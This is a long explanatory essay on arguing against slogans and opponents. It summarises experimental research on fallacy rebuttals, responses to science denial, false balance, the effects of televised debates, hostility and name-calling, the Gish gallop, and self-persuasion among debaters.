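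When the dispute involves a value or a party's reputation, it may help to cite someone from the listener's side. A conservative arguing against rent control could quote a left-wing economist who opposes it, and a progressive arguing for shorter prison sentences could quote a conservative judge. The quotation has to represent the person's view fairly, and the listener has to trust that person. Asking listeners whose judgment they trust on the issue is safer than guessing, since a conservative listener may regard the judge as a traitor.

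The Epstein experiments support this approach only indirectly, because participants read Carlson's and Rogan's criticism in a survey and did not hear it from a Democrat in an argument. Naming a politician can also do harm when listeners have mixed loyalties. In the experiments in *Endorsements vs. information*, partisan endorsers often made people less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and Trump's endorsement moved people in different directions. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely divided people. A progressive might therefore quote a Republican to a Republican friend but cite a doctor or a public record to a mixed group.

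Leaving the argument to one of the listener's allies makes most sense when the listener dismisses whatever the speaker says because of his party, or when the subject is the conduct of the listener's own leader. But, as Duke points out, it is difficult to get people to correct their own side. Many may be keeping quiet because they overestimate how harshly their allies would judge them. An opponent who knows such a person can share the evidence privately and let them decide whether to use it. Praising them publicly for their courage could easily make their friends doubt their loyalty.

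## Pointing out the fallacy in a slogan before an audience

People trained in logic often respond to a slogan by naming the fallacy in it. In several experiments, explaining such errors made audiences more resistant to bad arguments. An essay on an online forum about rationality is therefore too pessimistic in calling the tactic "almost totally ineffective" for convincing neutral listeners, at least when the speaker explains the error. The essay makes the same claim about changing an opponent's mind, and there it may be right, although there is little direct evidence.

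### Why the opponent may not budge

According to the essay, most people hear "that's a fallacy" as an attack, or at best as a request to defend the same conclusion with a better argument, rather than as an invitation to think again. The essay also argues that the fallacy often stems from a deeper belief, which the accusation doesn't address.

The essay's example is the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. A proud Scot reads about a crime and says that no Scotsman would do such a thing. When he learns that a Scotsman did, he says that no *true* Scotsman would. He has made his claim impossible to disprove by changing who counts as Scottish. Pointing this out takes away one of his defences, but he still believes that a single Scottish criminal would disgrace the nation. The essay recommends arguing with that belief instead. If a nation's character depends on its proportion of decent people, he can admit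 that the criminal is Scottish and stay proud of Scotland.

Party supporters commit the "no true Scotsman" fallacy when they say that no real conservative, or no real socialist, would take a bribe. An opponent could reply that every large party attracts some crooks and that one crook is little evidence about the other members. This reply lets the supporter accept the facts without giving up her party, but naming the fallacy does not.

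The essay gives no data for either reason. The nearest evidence is *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel and colleagues, 2021), a survey experiment with 2,228 participants. The researchers corrected people who were willing to share a false story. Stronger wording or more detail made little difference to whether people replied to the correction or accepted it. People who scored higher on analytic and open-minded thinking accepted corrections more readily, whatever the style. This suggests that the opponent's habits of thought matter more than the wording, but the study compared styles of correction in general, so it supports the essay only indirectly.

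### A vaccine denier and four possible responses

The best evidence about listeners comes from *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019), which reports six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Five concerned a vaccine against an invented disease, and one concerned action against climate change. Participants heard or read a radio discussion in which a science denier made two arguments. Some got no reply to his arguments, while others got a topic rebuttal (facts about the subject), a technique rebuttal (an explanation of his faulty reasoning), or both. Before and after the discussion, participants rated their attitude toward vaccination or climate action and their intention to act.

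In one exchange, the denier says that nobody can expect people to have the vaccine unless it is 100% safe. The full reply has three parts:

| Part of the reply | What the advocate says |
|---|---|
| Name of the technique | This is an "impossible expectation". |
| Explanation of the error | No medical product can be guaranteed 100% safe, whether it is aspirin or heart surgery. |
| Facts about the topic | The disease is far riskier than the vaccine, and official laboratories check every batch. |

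The first two parts are the technique rebuttal. The second part shows a listener who has never heard of impossible expectations that the denier's standard would also rule out aspirin. If the advocate gave only the name, the listener would have to work that out alone. Schmid and Betsch didn't test a reply that only named the technique, so the essay could still be right about labels given without an explanation.

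The table shows their combined results as standardised effects (*g*). Attitude results come from five of the experiments and intention results from all six.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Any reply, compared with no reply | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with no technique rebuttal | +0.31 | +0.31 |
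| Topic rebuttal, compared with no topic rebuttal | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Both rebuttals, compared with only one | +0.14 (not distinguishable from zero) | +0.09 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The discussion made people less favourable to vaccination or climate action on average, and the effect was largest when nobody answered the denier. Replies from an advocate reduced the effect, but in most of the experiments the audience still ended up less favourable than it had started. Someone who answers a slogan at a public meeting may therefore see the audience move toward the slogan and conclude that she failed, even though the audience would have moved further if she had said nothing.

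It may seem odd that any reply had an effect of 0.49 on attitudes while the two kinds of reply had effects of only 0.31 and 0.21. The reason is that half of the people who got no technique rebuttal did get a topic rebuttal. Suppose support for a vaccine falls by these amounts in four equally large groups:

| Fall in support (points out of 100) | No topic rebuttal | Topic rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| No technique rebuttal | 12 | 7 |
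| Technique rebuttal | 6 | 5 |

The effect of technique rebuttal, calculated as in the experiments, is the difference between the averages of the two rows:

(12 + 7) / 2 − (6 + 5) / 2 = 4 points.

But a technique rebuttal on its own saves 6 points (12 − 6) compared with silence. The effects of 0.31 and 0.21 therefore probably understate what a single good reply achieves compared with no reply.

Schmid and Betsch found no clear gain from combining the two kinds of rebuttal, so they conclude that one is enough, although the WHO advises using both. Their data don't rule out a useful gain in attitudes, plausibly as large as 0.32. The combination did slightly better in each of the smaller experiments and slightly worse in the largest. A speaker who can manage both kinds has no reason not to use them, but a nervous speaker can prepare just one.

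A speaker who covers several subjects needs less preparation to rebut the techniques behind arguments than to rebut the arguments topic by topic. WHO's guidance sorts arguments against vaccines into five topics, such as safety and trust, and five techniques: conspiracy theories, fake experts, selectivity, impossible expectations, and misrepresentation or false logic. Arguments about climate change use the same techniques on different topics.

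The climate experiment was a partial exception. The denier worsened attitudes toward climate action but had no detectable effect on people's intention to act, so a reply could do little to protect that intention. Technique rebuttal protected attitudes (*g* = 0.40) and topic rebuttal did not (−0.04), but both estimates are very uncertain because the experiment had only 148 participants.

### Conservative listeners

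In the two American vaccine experiments, the denier swayed conservatives more than liberals, and replying to him also made more difference among conservatives. When nobody answered him, support for vaccination, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell roughly 10 points more among conservatives than among liberals. A technique rebuttal kept support about 15 points higher among conservatives, and about 5 points higher among liberals, than no reply did. Topic rebuttal had almost the same effect.

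Conservatives may have gained more from the reply only because they lost more without one. Suppose liberals lose 8 points and conservatives 18 when nobody replies, and both lose 3 when somebody does. The reply then saves 5 points among liberals and 15 among conservatives. On this reading, the reply brought conservatives to about the same small loss as liberals, but wasn't especially suited to them.

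The result is the opposite of a backfire effect. But the "conservatives" here were not necessarily committed partisans. Schmid and Betsch had planned to use fixed political categories, but these produced very unequal groups, so they split the sample at its median, which was 37.5 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative). Someone exactly in the middle of the scale therefore counted as a conservative. The comparison was exploratory, and the German samples showed no sign of a similar difference.

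The experiments reveal nothing about whether the denier would have changed his mind, because he was a character in a script.

### Explanation or reassurance?

If technique rebuttals work by exposing bad reasoning, they should make the denier less convincing. In Schmid and Betsch's first two experiments, listeners who heard a technique rebuttal did not find the denier or his arguments noticeably less persuasive than other listeners did. The samples were small (112 and 164 people), so the experiments could have missed a modest difference.

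The replies may have worked partly through reassurance. In the fourth experiment, every reply ended by saying that the vaccine improves everyone's health and that "we recommend it", and the sixth experiment used the same materials. People who got no reply heard no such recommendation. To separate the effect of reassurance from that of rebuttal, researchers would need a group that hears an advocate recommend the vaccine without answering the denier's argument. If reassurance produced most of the effect, this would also explain why using both rebuttals added so little.

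A change of wording in the third experiment suggests how a technique rebuttal can go wrong. Near its end, the technique-only reply now called the denier's claims "not tenable", where it had previously made a statement about the risk of the disease. The reply worked less well than before, and listeners thought worse of the advocate's character than they did after the other replies. Schmid and Betsch suspected that the new sentence sounded too dismissive and replaced it, but the reply had also lost a reassuring fact. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) later found that even open hostility made only a trivial to small difference to persuasion, so the tone may not be the only cause.

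### When the myth comes last

Explaining faulty reasoning may be especially useful when the other side gets the last word. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Correction Placement and Type on Instagram*, Vraga, Kim and colleagues (2020) used the myth that emitting carbon dioxide is good because it is plant food. A fact-based correction explained that plants also need suitable temperatures and a steady supply of water. A logic-based correction, a kind of technique rebuttal, explained that the myth oversimplifies what plants need and included a cartoon applying the same faulty reasoning to ice cream. Four groups saw one of the two corrections either before or after the myth, and a fifth saw only the myth.

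John Cook, one of the researchers, reports in Cranky Uncle's *Which counters misinformation better* that the logic-based correction worked whether it came before or after the myth. The fact-based correction worked as well when it came after the myth, but when the myth came last, it cancelled out any benefit from the facts.

One possible explanation is that a listener who has learned that plants need water may not think of this when she hears that carbon dioxide feeds them. If she has learned that the argument ignores everything else plants need, she already has an answer. A debater who expects to speak first could therefore explain the mistake the opponent is likely to make.

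Cook points out that this was only one study and that researchers should test other subjects and fallacies. There is reason for caution, because results varied by topic in *Testing Logic-based and Humor-based Corrections for Science, Health, and Political Misinformation* (Vraga, Kim and Cook, 2019), an earlier experiment with logic-based and humorous corrections on climate change, gun control and HPV vaccination.

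### Straw men on one's own side

Pointing out a fallacy is only useful if some listeners have missed it. A small study by Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, suggests many do. It concerned the straw man fallacy, misrepresenting an opponent's view to make it easier to attack. In one example, a speaker said we should do more to help refugees fleeing war, and the other replied that we can't let "anyone and everyone" into the country without background checks.

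The 20 participants were all left-wing and very interested in politics. They read 30 such exchanges and rated the quality of each argument's reasoning from 1 to 10, after being told to disregard their own views. The table shows the average ratings of the second speaker's reply.

| Reply | Straw man | No straw man |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 6.01 | 7.09 |
| Right-wing | 2.50 | 3.12 |

Replies scored 0.85 points lower on average when they contained a straw man, and more than 3 points higher when they supported the participants' own side. A left-wing reply with a straw man therefore scored almost 3 points higher than a right-wing reply without one.

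The researchers then asked participants to explain their ratings. Participants mentioned the misrepresentation less than half the time and were not significantly better at noticing it on the other side. They may have noticed some straw men without mentioning them, since the interviewer never asked about fallacies. With 20 people, the study could also have missed a large difference between the two sides.

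The 0.85-point penalty is uncertain too, because the replies with straw men and those without were different arguments about different subjects. One reply in the comparison group told a supporter of abortion rights not to "use the gender card to justify murder", which many people would also call a misrepresentation. The study had no right-wing participants, so it can't show whether conservatives are any better at judging their own side's arguments.

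Still, partisans in an audience will probably overlook many bad arguments from their own side unless someone points them out. Seremeta and colleagues didn't test whether pointing them out would lower the ratings. A left-wing listener who learns that her side's reply was a straw man might lower her rating by a point and still prefer it to anything the right says.

### Training people to spot fallacies

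People can learn to notice fallacies fairly quickly. In *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news* (2023), Hruschka and Appel gave 58 German students a written lesson of about half an hour on five fallacies, including the straw man and the slippery slope. Another 58 students had a lesson of similar length on fake news. A week later, the first group was much better at identifying and explaining fallacies (*d* = 1.07). A randomly chosen student from that group would outscore one from the other group about 78 times in 100.

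This didn't make them better than the other group at telling real news from fake. Both groups may have improved, but every group in the experiment had a lesson, so there is no way to tell whether either did.

The test of fallacies was also somewhat one-sided. It had 12 fallacious arguments and three sound ones, and students earned points for identifying the fallacies but lost none for calling a sound argument fallacious. A student who called every argument fallacious would have got full marks on that part, though not on the part that asked for explanations. The lesson also began with five arguments that were all fallacious. It didn't make students generally suspicious of news, since they rated both real and fake stories as slightly more accurate than the other group did. But the experiment can't rule out that some learned to suspect arguments too readily, which would be a problem in a political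 discussion.

### Describing the slogan fairly

An accusation of fallacy can itself be a straw man. A speaker might say that "Defund the police" is absurd because a city without police would be lawless. But most people in Glass's survey took the slogan to mean moving some money to social services, and anyone who reads it that way will think the speaker is attacking a view they don't hold.

In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (2026), Younis tested how onlookers react when a speaker misrepresents an opponent's view. In three experiments with 200 people each, participants read exchanges between two people who disagreed about which of two charities to support. The second speaker restated the first speaker's view accurately, misrepresented it or didn't restate it. In every version, the second speaker then gave the same argument for the other charity.

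Misrepresentation lowered trust in the speaker by a little over a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and made the response seem about 0.7 points less reasonable. It did not detectably change how persuasive people found the speaker or which charity they would choose. Younis suggests that participants judged the speaker's fairness separately from the reasons for supporting each charity, which seems sensible because those reasons were the same each time.

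The lost trust could still matter later. If the speaker then cites crime figures the audience can't check, people who caught him misdescribing a slogan may doubt the figures too. The experiment didn't test this, since it covered only one exchange, on a subject chosen to avoid politics.

Restating the other view accurately was no better than leaving it out, which is slightly disappointing for people who advise debaters to begin with a fair summary of the other side. But in a preliminary test, people rated the accurate summaries only 4.9 out of 7 for accuracy on average, so an excellent summary might do more. The advice is also largely about making the opponent feel understood, and these participants were onlookers.

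### "Why are there still monkeys?"

Some slogans are questions meant to have no good answer. Little and Sulik (2025), in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, studied replies to one used against evolution: "If humans evolved from monkeys, why are there still monkeys?" They first collected 100 replies from Twitter, of which 42% insulted the person who posted the slogan, 32% explained something about evolution and 28% used an analogy (some did more than one). Many of the insults called the person uneducated, but in the researchers' later sample, people who rejected evolution reported about as much education as those who accepted it.

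Three possible replies show what each kind requires of a listener. The first and third were written for this comparison, and Little and Sulik tested the second.

| Reply | What the listener has to work out |
|---|---|
| "That's a straw man. Nobody who understands evolution believes that." | What the slogan gets wrong, and what evolution does say |
| "If you are descended from your grandparents, why do you still have cousins?" | That living monkeys correspond to cousins, and why this answers the question |
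| "The question assumes that a new species has to replace the old one. Evolution works more like a family tree. Humans and today's monkeys share ancestors, and one branch can change a lot without the others dying out." | Very little |

The first reply fails in the way the essay describes, because the listener hears that an argument is bad but gets no reason to agree. It also sounds evasive because it leaves the question unanswered.

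The second reply is a counter-meme, which copies the slogan's form to show that the same reasoning leads to a silly conclusion. It is short and easy to repeat, but a listener can follow it only if she already thinks of monkeys as relatives of humans rather than ancestors, which is what the slogan's user has misunderstood.

The third contains both points that a university teacher on the blog Violent Metaphors looked for when she set the question in an exam: that humans and monkeys share an ancestor, and that evolution doesn't proceed in a line with each species replacing the last. She also gave credit for recognising that "monkey" is an everyday word, not a scientific group. The reply therefore doesn't begin by insisting that humans never evolved from monkeys, since the shared ancestor may well have looked like something most people would call a monkey. Even then, the slogan would be wrong,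 because some descendants of an ancient monkey could become human while others remained monkeys.

Little and Sulik tested explanations and analogies with 505 Americans, about half of whom did not accept that humans developed from earlier species. Each person rated the slogan, a literal explanation of its mistake and two analogies. They rated how well they understood each one, how effective its reasoning was and how much it persuaded them.

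Explanations scored about 20 points higher than analogies on a 100-point scale, whether or not people accepted evolution. Analogies that copied the slogan's form scored about 4 points lower than those that didn't. Analogies about religion, such as the question of why there are still Catholics if Protestants split off from them, scored about 5 points lower than analogies about families or technology. Their inventors may have expected religious opponents to find them familiar.

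To people who didn't accept evolution, the explanation seemed about as effective and persuasive as the slogan, while the analogies did worse than the explanation. A counter-meme may therefore leave the slogan looking like the stronger argument to a sceptical audience.

Little and Sulik call such replies potentially counter-productive, but their experiment doesn't show that a counter-meme is worse than silence. Everyone saw the same kinds of reply, and the researchers asked people to rate how persuasive the replies were instead of measuring their belief in evolution again. The study covered only one slogan and didn't test whether a witty analogy would reach more people online than a careful explanation.

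The results don't rule out comparisons. Two of the three literal explanations contained one, describing monkeys as "more like our cousins" or evolution as "more like a tree", and the successful correction about plant food included the ice-cream cartoon. These replies also explained the mistake, so the listener didn't have to work out the point of the comparison.

### Political slogans

Political slogans also prompt counter-memes. Someone who hears "Taxation is theft" may ask whether parking fines are robbery, and someone who hears "Capital punishment is murder" may ask whether prison is kidnapping. Each question makes a point, but probably only the asker's allies will enjoy it.

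A speaker could explain the second slogan's weakness without naming the noncentral fallacy: "An execution follows a trial, so calling it murder doesn't settle whether the state should be allowed to kill someone it has convicted." The speaker thereby acknowledges that the question is still open, which matters if part of the audience opposes the death penalty.

Calling a slogan like "Taxation is theft" a fallacy is riskier than correcting a vaccine denier, because the disagreement is often about values. Listeners who share a libertarian's view of consent may reasonably think the speaker is trying to win a moral argument by defining terms.

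Technique rebuttals fit better when a political argument contains a mistake that people on either side could recognise. "Gun laws are pointless because criminals still get guns" and "Border fences are pointless because people still get over them" both treat a policy as pointless unless it works perfectly. A speaker could reply that a law or a fence can be worthwhile without stopping everyone, and that the useful question is how many shootings or crossings it prevents and at what cost. Using one example from each side might make the explanation seem fairer, although the experiments described here didn't test this.

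### A bad argument for a true conclusion

Showing that an argument is bad doesn't show that its conclusion is false. People who assume it does commit what philosophers sometimes call the fallacy fallacy. For example, a man may say that vaccines are safe because his cousin had one and feels fine. His cousin's experience is very weak evidence, but vaccines are safe.

The same mistake can mislead an audience. Suppose a woman at a public meeting thinks there is a 50% chance that burglary in her county has risen. A speaker says it has, because thieves broke into two houses on his street, and she raises her estimate to 70%. Someone else then explains that two burglaries on one street are almost no evidence of a rise across the county. If she agrees, she should go back to about 50%. If she drops to 30%, she has treated a bad argument for one conclusion as evidence for the opposite.

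A partial exception is that if an expert with plenty of time to prepare can offer only bad arguments, listeners have some reason to suspect that there are no good ones. A person shouting a slogan at a meeting is rarely in that position. She may have chosen the slogan because it was short, or because everyone around her was shouting it.

This gives an honest speaker a reason to use both kinds of rebuttal, even if the combination persuades no more people than either one alone. Explaining the mistake about the two burglaries returns the listener to what she believed before she heard the slogan, but she needs the police figures to find out whether burglary has risen.

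The essay also suggests a better way to raise a fallacy with an opponent, which is to ask her to reconsider: "You could be right about burglary, but I don't think those two break-ins show it. Is there anything else that makes you think so?" According to the essay, most people don't hear that request in the word "fallacy". She may reply with a better argument, and the speaker should be ready for that.

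## Debating a hostile opponent

Even a speaker who can explain what is wrong with a slogan may make a badly supported claim look like one side of a reasonable dispute by agreeing to debate it. If she refuses, though, the slogan may go unanswered. The experiments suggest that she should usually attend if the debate will go ahead without her, and that losing her temper will reduce the audience's respect for her more than its support.

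### Whether to accept

False balance means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one of them. Journalists can do this while trying to be objective, for example by inviting one scientist who says vaccines are beneficial and one campaigner who denies it. Viewers may conclude that experts are evenly divided.

Many political debates don't have this problem. No evidence settles whether taxation is theft, so a libertarian and a social democrat can reasonably get equal time. But if the question is whether burglary has risen, the evidence may clearly favour one answer.

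In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested two ways to reduce the influence of science deniers on 887 people, almost all students at German universities. Participants watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine against an invented disease. In some versions three advocates for the vaccine faced three deniers, and in others five advocates faced one denier. In the second and third experiments, some participants first read a short explanation of false balance, which didn't say whether the discussion they were about to watch was an example of it.

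Outnumbering the denier made no detectable difference, even in the third experiment, where all six guests spoke. The explanation did help, and the table compares its effect with that of having an advocate answer the denier. These effects are calculated from the published test results and standardised by the spread of individual changes, so they aren't directly comparable with the effects in the previous section.

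| Protection against the denier | Warning, experiment 2 | Warning, experiment 3 | Reply, experiment 2 | Reply, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward the vaccine | 0.28 | 0.11 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Intention to have it | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Confidence in its safety and in the authorities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The warning about false balance protected people less than a reply did, but it seemed to work whether or not anyone replied. An invited speaker can therefore ask the organisers to explain false balance at the start and still prepare her answers. Schmid and colleagues caution that the warning might work less well on people with less education. In a political debate, a host who gives the warning may also seem to be taking sides.

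Advice based on the radio experiments in the previous section is to refuse a debate if refusing will cancel it, and to attend if it will go ahead anyway, because a reply usually limited the damage but didn't prevent it. There are exceptions for events that aren't serious and for speakers whose safety is at risk.

An invited speaker rarely knows whether her refusal would cancel the event. Suppose support for a vaccine would fall by 3 points per listener if she debates the denier, by 10 if he speaks unopposed, and not at all if the organisers cancel. If *p* is the chance that her refusal leads them to cancel, the expected fall after she refuses is

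10 × (1 − *p*).

This is less than 3 only if *p* is above 0.7, so on these invented figures she should refuse only if cancellation is quite likely. Audience size matters too. If 300 people would come to hear the denier alone and 1,000 would come to a debate, the total damage is the same (300 × 10 = 1,000 × 3). A famous scientist who would more than triple the audience could do more harm by attending than by staying at home.

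Trying to get a debate cancelled is much harder to justify when the disagreement is about values or the evidence is mixed, because cancelling could keep the audience from hearing a reasonable case and the speaker from finding out that she is wrong.

Fear of a backfire effect is a poor reason to refuse a debate, because replies to science deniers were effective even with listeners who already doubted vaccines. Cornelia Betsch, who worked on both sets of experiments, told Scientific American that this fear has kept some people out of public discussions with deniers.

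### What televised debates achieve

Candidates for high office usually accept debates because they hope to win votes. In *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, Le Pennec and Pons (2019) tested whether debates do win votes, using surveys from 62 elections in ten countries. Interviewers asked people before the election how they intended to vote, and afterwards how they had voted. The two answers matched for 71% of people first interviewed 60 days before the election, and for about 88% of those first interviewed on the last day.

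If debates help people make up their minds, this share should jump after a debate. The researchers looked at 56 televised debates and found no jump. Given their margin of error, a debate could account for at most 3% of the 17-point rise, or about half a percentage point. They found no effect even among people who reported watching.

This method can detect changes that ordinary polls miss. If a debate moves ten voters to the left and ten to the right, the poll totals stay the same, but all 20 now give an answer that matches their eventual vote.

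Jun and Lee (2025) analysed the same data in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*. They assumed that debates don't confuse people who have already decided, and that people interviewed closer to the election are at least as likely to have settled on a candidate as those interviewed earlier. They did not assume that people interviewed before and after a debate were otherwise alike. On these assumptions, a debate raises the share of settled voters by at most about 0.7 percentage points.

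That figure includes people who had already decided and whom no debate could have settled further. The persuasion rate leaves them out:

persuasion rate = rise in the share of settled voters / share who would not have settled without the debate.

If 23% of voters would not have settled without the debate, a rise of 0.7 points gives a persuasion rate of 0.7 / 23, or about 3%. This is roughly the maximum that Jun and Lee report. The 3% in the original study measures something else.

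These are averages for debates held up to 2017, so a disastrous performance could still matter. Some effects may also disappear before most surveys can detect them. Le Pennec and Pons cite a laboratory experiment in which the last presidential debate of 2004 had large immediate effects on how viewers rated the candidates. Their own study looked at voters one to three days after a debate.

They also cite experiments in low-income democracies where untelevised debates between parliamentary candidates substantially affected votes. Voters there may have known little about the candidates beforehand. A debate between two unknown candidates for a town council could therefore change more votes than one between two presidential candidates whom voters have been watching for a year.

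### Do relationships matter more than debates?

The author Sarah Stein Lubrano says in an interview published as The New Republic's *Transcript* (2026) that communities and relationships shape political views far more than op-eds and debates do.

Le Pennec and Pons partly agree. They estimate that 17% to 29% of voters make up their minds in the last two months of a campaign. Neither debates nor natural disasters seemed to explain this, so they suggest that the media, campaign activists, and conversations with family, friends and coworkers matter more. But they reached this conclusion by elimination and didn't measure how many votes a friend changes. Their list also includes the media, which publish op-eds.

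Op-eds can change attitudes too, as Rand Paul's article on the flat tax did. Friends tend to agree about politics, but this is weak evidence that they influenced each other, because people often choose friends and communities that already suit them.

Lubrano is probably right about televised election debates, at least about their effect on votes. The claim about op-eds needs a fairer comparison, since a friendship may involve hundreds of conversations and an op-ed takes five minutes to read. Friends also use arguments. If a woman changes her mind about rent control because her sister explained it well, both the relationship and the argument may have contributed.

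### How much rudeness costs with an audience

Schmid and Werner ran four experiments with 3,226 Americans, who read an invented social media argument between a science denier and an advocate for science. Three experiments were about a vaccine and one was about genetically modified (GM) food. In the hostile versions, the speakers used swear words, insults and capital letters but made the same arguments.

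The last two experiments included a civil reply, a hostile reply and no reply. The table shows how much higher support was after each reply than after none, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Civil reply | Hostile reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward vaccination | +7.0 | +5.5 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | +6.1 | +5.2 |
| Attitude toward GM food | +9.8 | +8.0 |
| Intention to buy GM food | +8.1 | +8.2 |

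A hostile reply kept about 80% of the benefit for attitudes, and even more for intentions. Across all the experiments that compared the two tones, hostility reduced the effect on attitudes by *d* = 0.13 and the effect on intentions by *d* = 0.08, though the reduction for intentions was too small to distinguish from zero.

Hostility damaged the speaker's reputation far more than their persuasiveness. Readers rated hostile replies as much less competent than civil ones (*d* = 0.80). The denier lost a similar amount of respect when he was hostile, and he too remained nearly as persuasive as when he was civil.

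Oddly, readers thought much less of the reply but still responded to it almost as well. Schmid and Werner suggest that anger may offset some of its harm, for example by making a speaker seem authentic or showing how outrageous the other claim is. A simpler possibility is that readers judged the arguments separately from the speaker's manners, as onlookers seemed to do when a speaker misrepresented an opponent.

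The experiments probably make anger look safer than it is. The researchers wrote the hostile replies by adding insults to a well-prepared argument, but someone who is really angry may forget the argument. The insults also weren't aimed at the participants, but a listener who shares the opponent's view may feel that they are aimed at her too.

### Name-calling

Name-calling seems to hurt the person who does it. *New study indicates that name-calling in politics tends to backfire* (Staloch, 2023) describes an online survey in which Aaron Dusso and Sydnee Perkins showed 2,016 Americans invented news reports about election rallies. In some reports, a candidate called an opponent "heartless" or "crooked". Participants rated the attacker lower for it but did not rate the target lower.

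Democrats penalized attackers from both parties, while Republicans penalized only Democratic attackers. A Republican who insults a Democrat in front of Republicans may therefore face little penalty, but this evidence comes from one survey about fictional candidates, which couldn't test what happens when a politician repeats the same nickname for years.

These results agree with those on hostile replies: in both cases, the insult mainly damaged the speaker's standing. That damage matters more to a candidate, who needs that standing to win votes, than to an anonymous person correcting a claim about vaccines.

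### How tone changes the opponent's reply

Civility more clearly benefits the conversation itself. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked more than 3,300 party supporters in the US and UK to describe their position on an issue they cared about. ChatGPT then wrote a counterargument, which they replied to. The researchers randomly varied whether the counterargument used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it showed willingness to compromise, and whether it mentioned a party.

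A reply counted as high-quality if it gave a properly explained reason or showed willingness to compromise, and was respectful and free of partisan attacks. Using evidence instead of emotion raised the chance of such a reply by 6 percentage points, openness to compromise raised it by 5, and respect raised it by 9. Leaving out the writer's party raised it by 4 or 5. The researchers estimate that all four together raise the chance from 24% to 47%.

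For example, a man who opposes rent control might hear someone at a public meeting shout that landlords are parasites. He could reply, "Some landlords do neglect repairs, and I'd support more inspections. But I worry that rent control will mean fewer flats to let, and I've brought figures from two cities that tried it." He offers a compromise and evidence, and doesn't mention that he votes Conservative.

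Participants who read respectful or evidence-based counterarguments also said they were more open to other views. But none of the four features detectably changed participants' positions on the issue or how certain they were. Because everyone read a counterargument, these results only compare different versions and don't show whether reading one changes people's views.

Schmid and Werner measured how onlookers felt about vaccines and GM food, while Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues measured how the person under challenge replied, so the two studies of tone don't conflict. Losing her temper once need not ruin a speaker's case with the audience, but she has a stronger reason to stay calm if she wants a useful answer from her opponent, especially since abuse made people's positions more extreme in Velez and Liu's experiments.

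Evidence and openness to compromise improved replies by similar amounts whether or not the counterargument was respectful. So someone who has already been sarcastic can still improve the conversation by citing a figure or conceding a point.

### A dozen claims in two minutes

Some debaters list so many weak claims that nobody could answer them all in the time available. Critics call this a Gish gallop, after Duane Gish, an American creationist known for it. It works because making a claim takes less time than correcting it. If each claim takes ten seconds and each answer takes a minute, an opponent needs twelve minutes to answer two minutes of claims. If she has only two minutes to reply, she will leave ten claims unanswered, and listeners may assume she had no answer to them.

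Suppose an opponent of a wind farm says that turbines kill birds, make people ill, stop working in cold weather, spoil the view, lower house prices and never produce as much energy as it took to build them. An advocate who calls all of this nonsense will be wrong, because turbines do kill some birds. Even if each claim in a list of twelve had only a 5% chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be

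1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

When an opponent makes several independent claims, it is safer for a debater to concede the true ones and then choose which of the others to answer. If she answers only the weakest, listeners may notice that she avoided the rest. She could instead ask her opponent which claim he considers strongest and answer that one properly. If it turns out to be wrong, the audience has some reason to doubt his other claims, and he can't complain that she picked an easy target.

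She can also answer several claims together if they share a mistake. The points about birds, the view and cold weather may all assume that a power source is worthless if it has any drawbacks. Explaining this mistake once, which is a technique rebuttal, leaves time for facts about the claim that matters most. She can publish answers to the other claims and tell the audience where to find them.

The best protection is to agree in advance to discuss one claim at a time. The denier in the radio experiments made only two arguments, so the experiments can't show how well any of these answers would work against twelve.

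Making many points isn't always a trick. Someone who has studied wind farms for years may have twelve good objections to them. If she has to defend one, she will have more to say about it, while a person using the list to overwhelm an opponent will probably move on to the next item.

### What debating does to the debaters

Preparing for a debate can make a speaker more certain without giving her better reasons. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (*Self-Persuasion*, 2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters learned the subject and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions before the debate. The researchers paid them for accuracy.

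One motion criticised the European Union's freedom of movement. Debaters had to estimate how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. The Schengen Area lets people cross most borders in Europe without passport checks. A figure above 35% would help the side arguing against free movement.

Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups gave the same estimates on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters thought that facts helpful to their own side were more likely to be true, which opened a gap of about 7 percentage points between the sides. A gap of about 6 points also appeared in how likely they thought their position was to win in other rooms, where other people were arguing it. It was much less clear whether debaters would give more money to charities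 that supported their side.

The debate did not close these gaps. After an hour of argument, the gap in factual beliefs was about 5 points and the gap in confidence about 8, and neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The debaters had listened, since they counted more good arguments for the other side than before. Prizes ten times as large made no reliable difference. More experienced debaters showed less bias about facts but were just as prone to overconfidence in their position.

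These gaps are modest, about a fifth of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies, and each side had moved only about half that distance. Committed partisans might move less because they are already confident, or more because they prepare for years instead of 15 minutes. Encouragingly, debaters with different political views, as opposed to different assigned sides, showed some signs of converging after the debate.

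A speaker can guard against being persuaded by her own preparation by writing down her best estimate of the disputed figures before she starts. If she thought there was a 60% chance that burglary had risen and now thinks it is 80%, she should be able to name the evidence that changed her mind. If she has only practised her speech, she should probably go back to 60%.

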